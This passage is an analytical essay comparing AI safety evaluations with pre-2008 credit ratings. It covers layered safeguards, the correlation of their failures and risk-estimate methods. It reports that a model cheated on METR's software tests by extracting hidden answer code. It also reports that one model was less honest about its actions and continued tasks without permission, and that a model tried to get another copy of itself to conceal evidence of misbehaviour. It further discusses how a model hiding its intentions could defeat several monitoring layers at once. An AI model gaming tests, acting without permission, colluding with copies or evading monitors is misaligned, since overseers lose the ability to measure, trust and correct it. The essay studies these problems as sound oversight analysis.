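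There is some evidence that bad test results change decisions. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well it does what people want. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest about what it had done and continued tasks without asking permission. The rating agency that Griffin and Tang studied, by contrast, usually departed from its model to give a better rating. OpenAI may not have lost much by cancelling, though, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old.

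OpenAI's September pause in training and testing its most capable models is stronger evidence, because the company says the pause hurt its competitive position and now cites this as a reason for common standards. A strict rating agency had the same problem, because arrangers could take their business elsewhere. Anthropic's policy reflects this pressure too. If the company has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument for safety, but the promise applies only while it keeps that lead. GovAI thinks that being honest about such constraints is better, on balance, than retaining commitments a company will not follow.

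### Three answers for one model

AI testing has a further problem that CDO ratings did not have, because the model being tested can exploit the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated task length depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

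| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR said it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and would not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so METR's conclusion depended partly on data from the company whose model it was evaluating.

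OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post. METR says that their review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on private information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An earlier METR report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, carried the same notice and gave a best estimate of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

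At least four press reports repeated the warning about GPT-5.6 Sol. R&D World gave all three estimates and quoted METR's verdict on them. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) put the problem in its headline, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* said the numbers were barely usable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the test to a scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

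Investors in a AAA tranche usually got much less warning. But the caveat was easy to keep in this case, because the measurement's unreliability was the news. Even so, Transformer wrote that 11.3 hours put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, a comparison that requires a more reliable figure than METR thought it had. Caveats are more likely to be dropped once a number becomes routine and someone has to enter it in a spreadsheet or compliance form.

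### Safeguards that fail together

The rating agencies counted diversification twice because one group rated the mortgage securities and another accepted those ratings as inputs. Anthropic's policy could allow a similar gap in outside review. Since July, the policy has explicitly allowed different reviewers to take different sections of a Risk Report, as long as someone outside the company reviews each section. A biologist could approve the section on weapons and a security expert the section on theft without either noticing that the two sections relied on incompatible assumptions. The policy does require an overall risk assessment, but the outsider who reviews it may not have seen all the sections behind it. Only people who work for Anthropic or help govern it are required to see the whole report.

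OpenAI comes closer to checking how the parts fit together. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. At each stage, the company considers whether its protections are sufficient together. These include sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach, and monitoring of its behaviour. If one layer fails, others are supposed to prevent harm or raise an alarm.

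How much safety the extra layers add depends on how correlated their failures are, as it did with tranches. Suppose there are four layers, each of which fails to stop a dangerous action 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But suppose that in one attempt out of ten the model hides its intentions well, and each layer's failure rate is 55 percent in those attempts and 5 percent otherwise. All four now fail together in 0.9 percent of attempts, about 90 times as often. Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal this, because each still fails 10 percent of the time on average.

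METR's post describes a possible shared cause of this kind. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught this, but said it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Low default rates during the housing boom were ambiguous in the same way.

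### Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody trades the risk of AI catastrophe the way dealers traded index tranches, so forecasters cannot adjust their probabilities to fit a market price and mistake the match for evidence. But they also cannot get an early warning like the hedge fund losses of May 2005.

The lack of a record of catastrophes is a bigger handicap. Reaching 2070 without an AI catastrophe is only about twice as likely if the risk is 5 percent as it is if the risk is 50 percent. Survival would therefore do little to show which estimate was right, and a forecaster who was overconfident in either direction could keep a good reputation.

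AI risk has no tranches either, so an arranger cannot search for the worst set of assets that still earns a top rating and then sell the result. Auditors also don't require a standard model. Soares and Carlsmith published estimates that differ by a factor of more than 13, and neither had to justify his estimate to a finance department. A bank's quant whose prices were that far from other banks' would have had trouble with Totem, the consensus pricing service.

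This variety makes it less likely that everyone will repeat one mistake, but it may not last. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, with the working title Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Common standards would make it easier for a developer to be careful without falling behind. They could also give every developer the same blind spot, as the Gaussian copula did in finance, unless the body encourages people to test models in ways the standard does not require.

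### Dividing the blame

The case for blaming inputs and incentives is stronger for AI risk estimates than for the copula. The copula's Gaussian shape was a source of error for very safe assets, whereas Carlsmith's multiplication cannot give a wrong answer for his scenario if the inputs are right. But some versions add an assumption. A simulation that draws each step's value independently in effect uses the copula for independent variables.

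If the steps were removed, someone who gave only a total, or called an argument for safety "strong", would still have to assume something about whether warnings will come and whether people will respond. Writing out the steps exposes those assumptions, and numbers make some errors easier to prove, at least for steps that people can observe. It is hard to say what evidence would show that an argument was weaker than its writer claimed. This supports keeping the steps and paying independent people to audit them, especially for causes that affect several steps at once.

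The opposing argument is that the quants' published warnings had little effect because a single correlation was so convenient to trade on and audit. Carlsmith's 5.1 percent, a product of six judgments, is convenient in the same way. He published his doubts along with it, but a reader who wants one figure will remember the percentage. People who design a method can foresee this and share responsibility for it, even if they state the caveats clearly.

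How much responsibility estimators share depends on what others do with the figure. Anthropic and OpenAI base their decisions on categories and arguments, so for now this charge is weaker against AI risk estimates than it was against the copula in 2006. It would be much stronger if a regulator set a maximum probability of catastrophe. Suppose the limit was 4 percent and a developer's estimate used Carlsmith's six probabilities. Lowering each by five percentage points would reduce the overall estimate from 5.1 to 3.0 percent, below the limit. Each new probability would be as easy to defend as the old one, and an auditor who checked them one at a time would probably accept them all.
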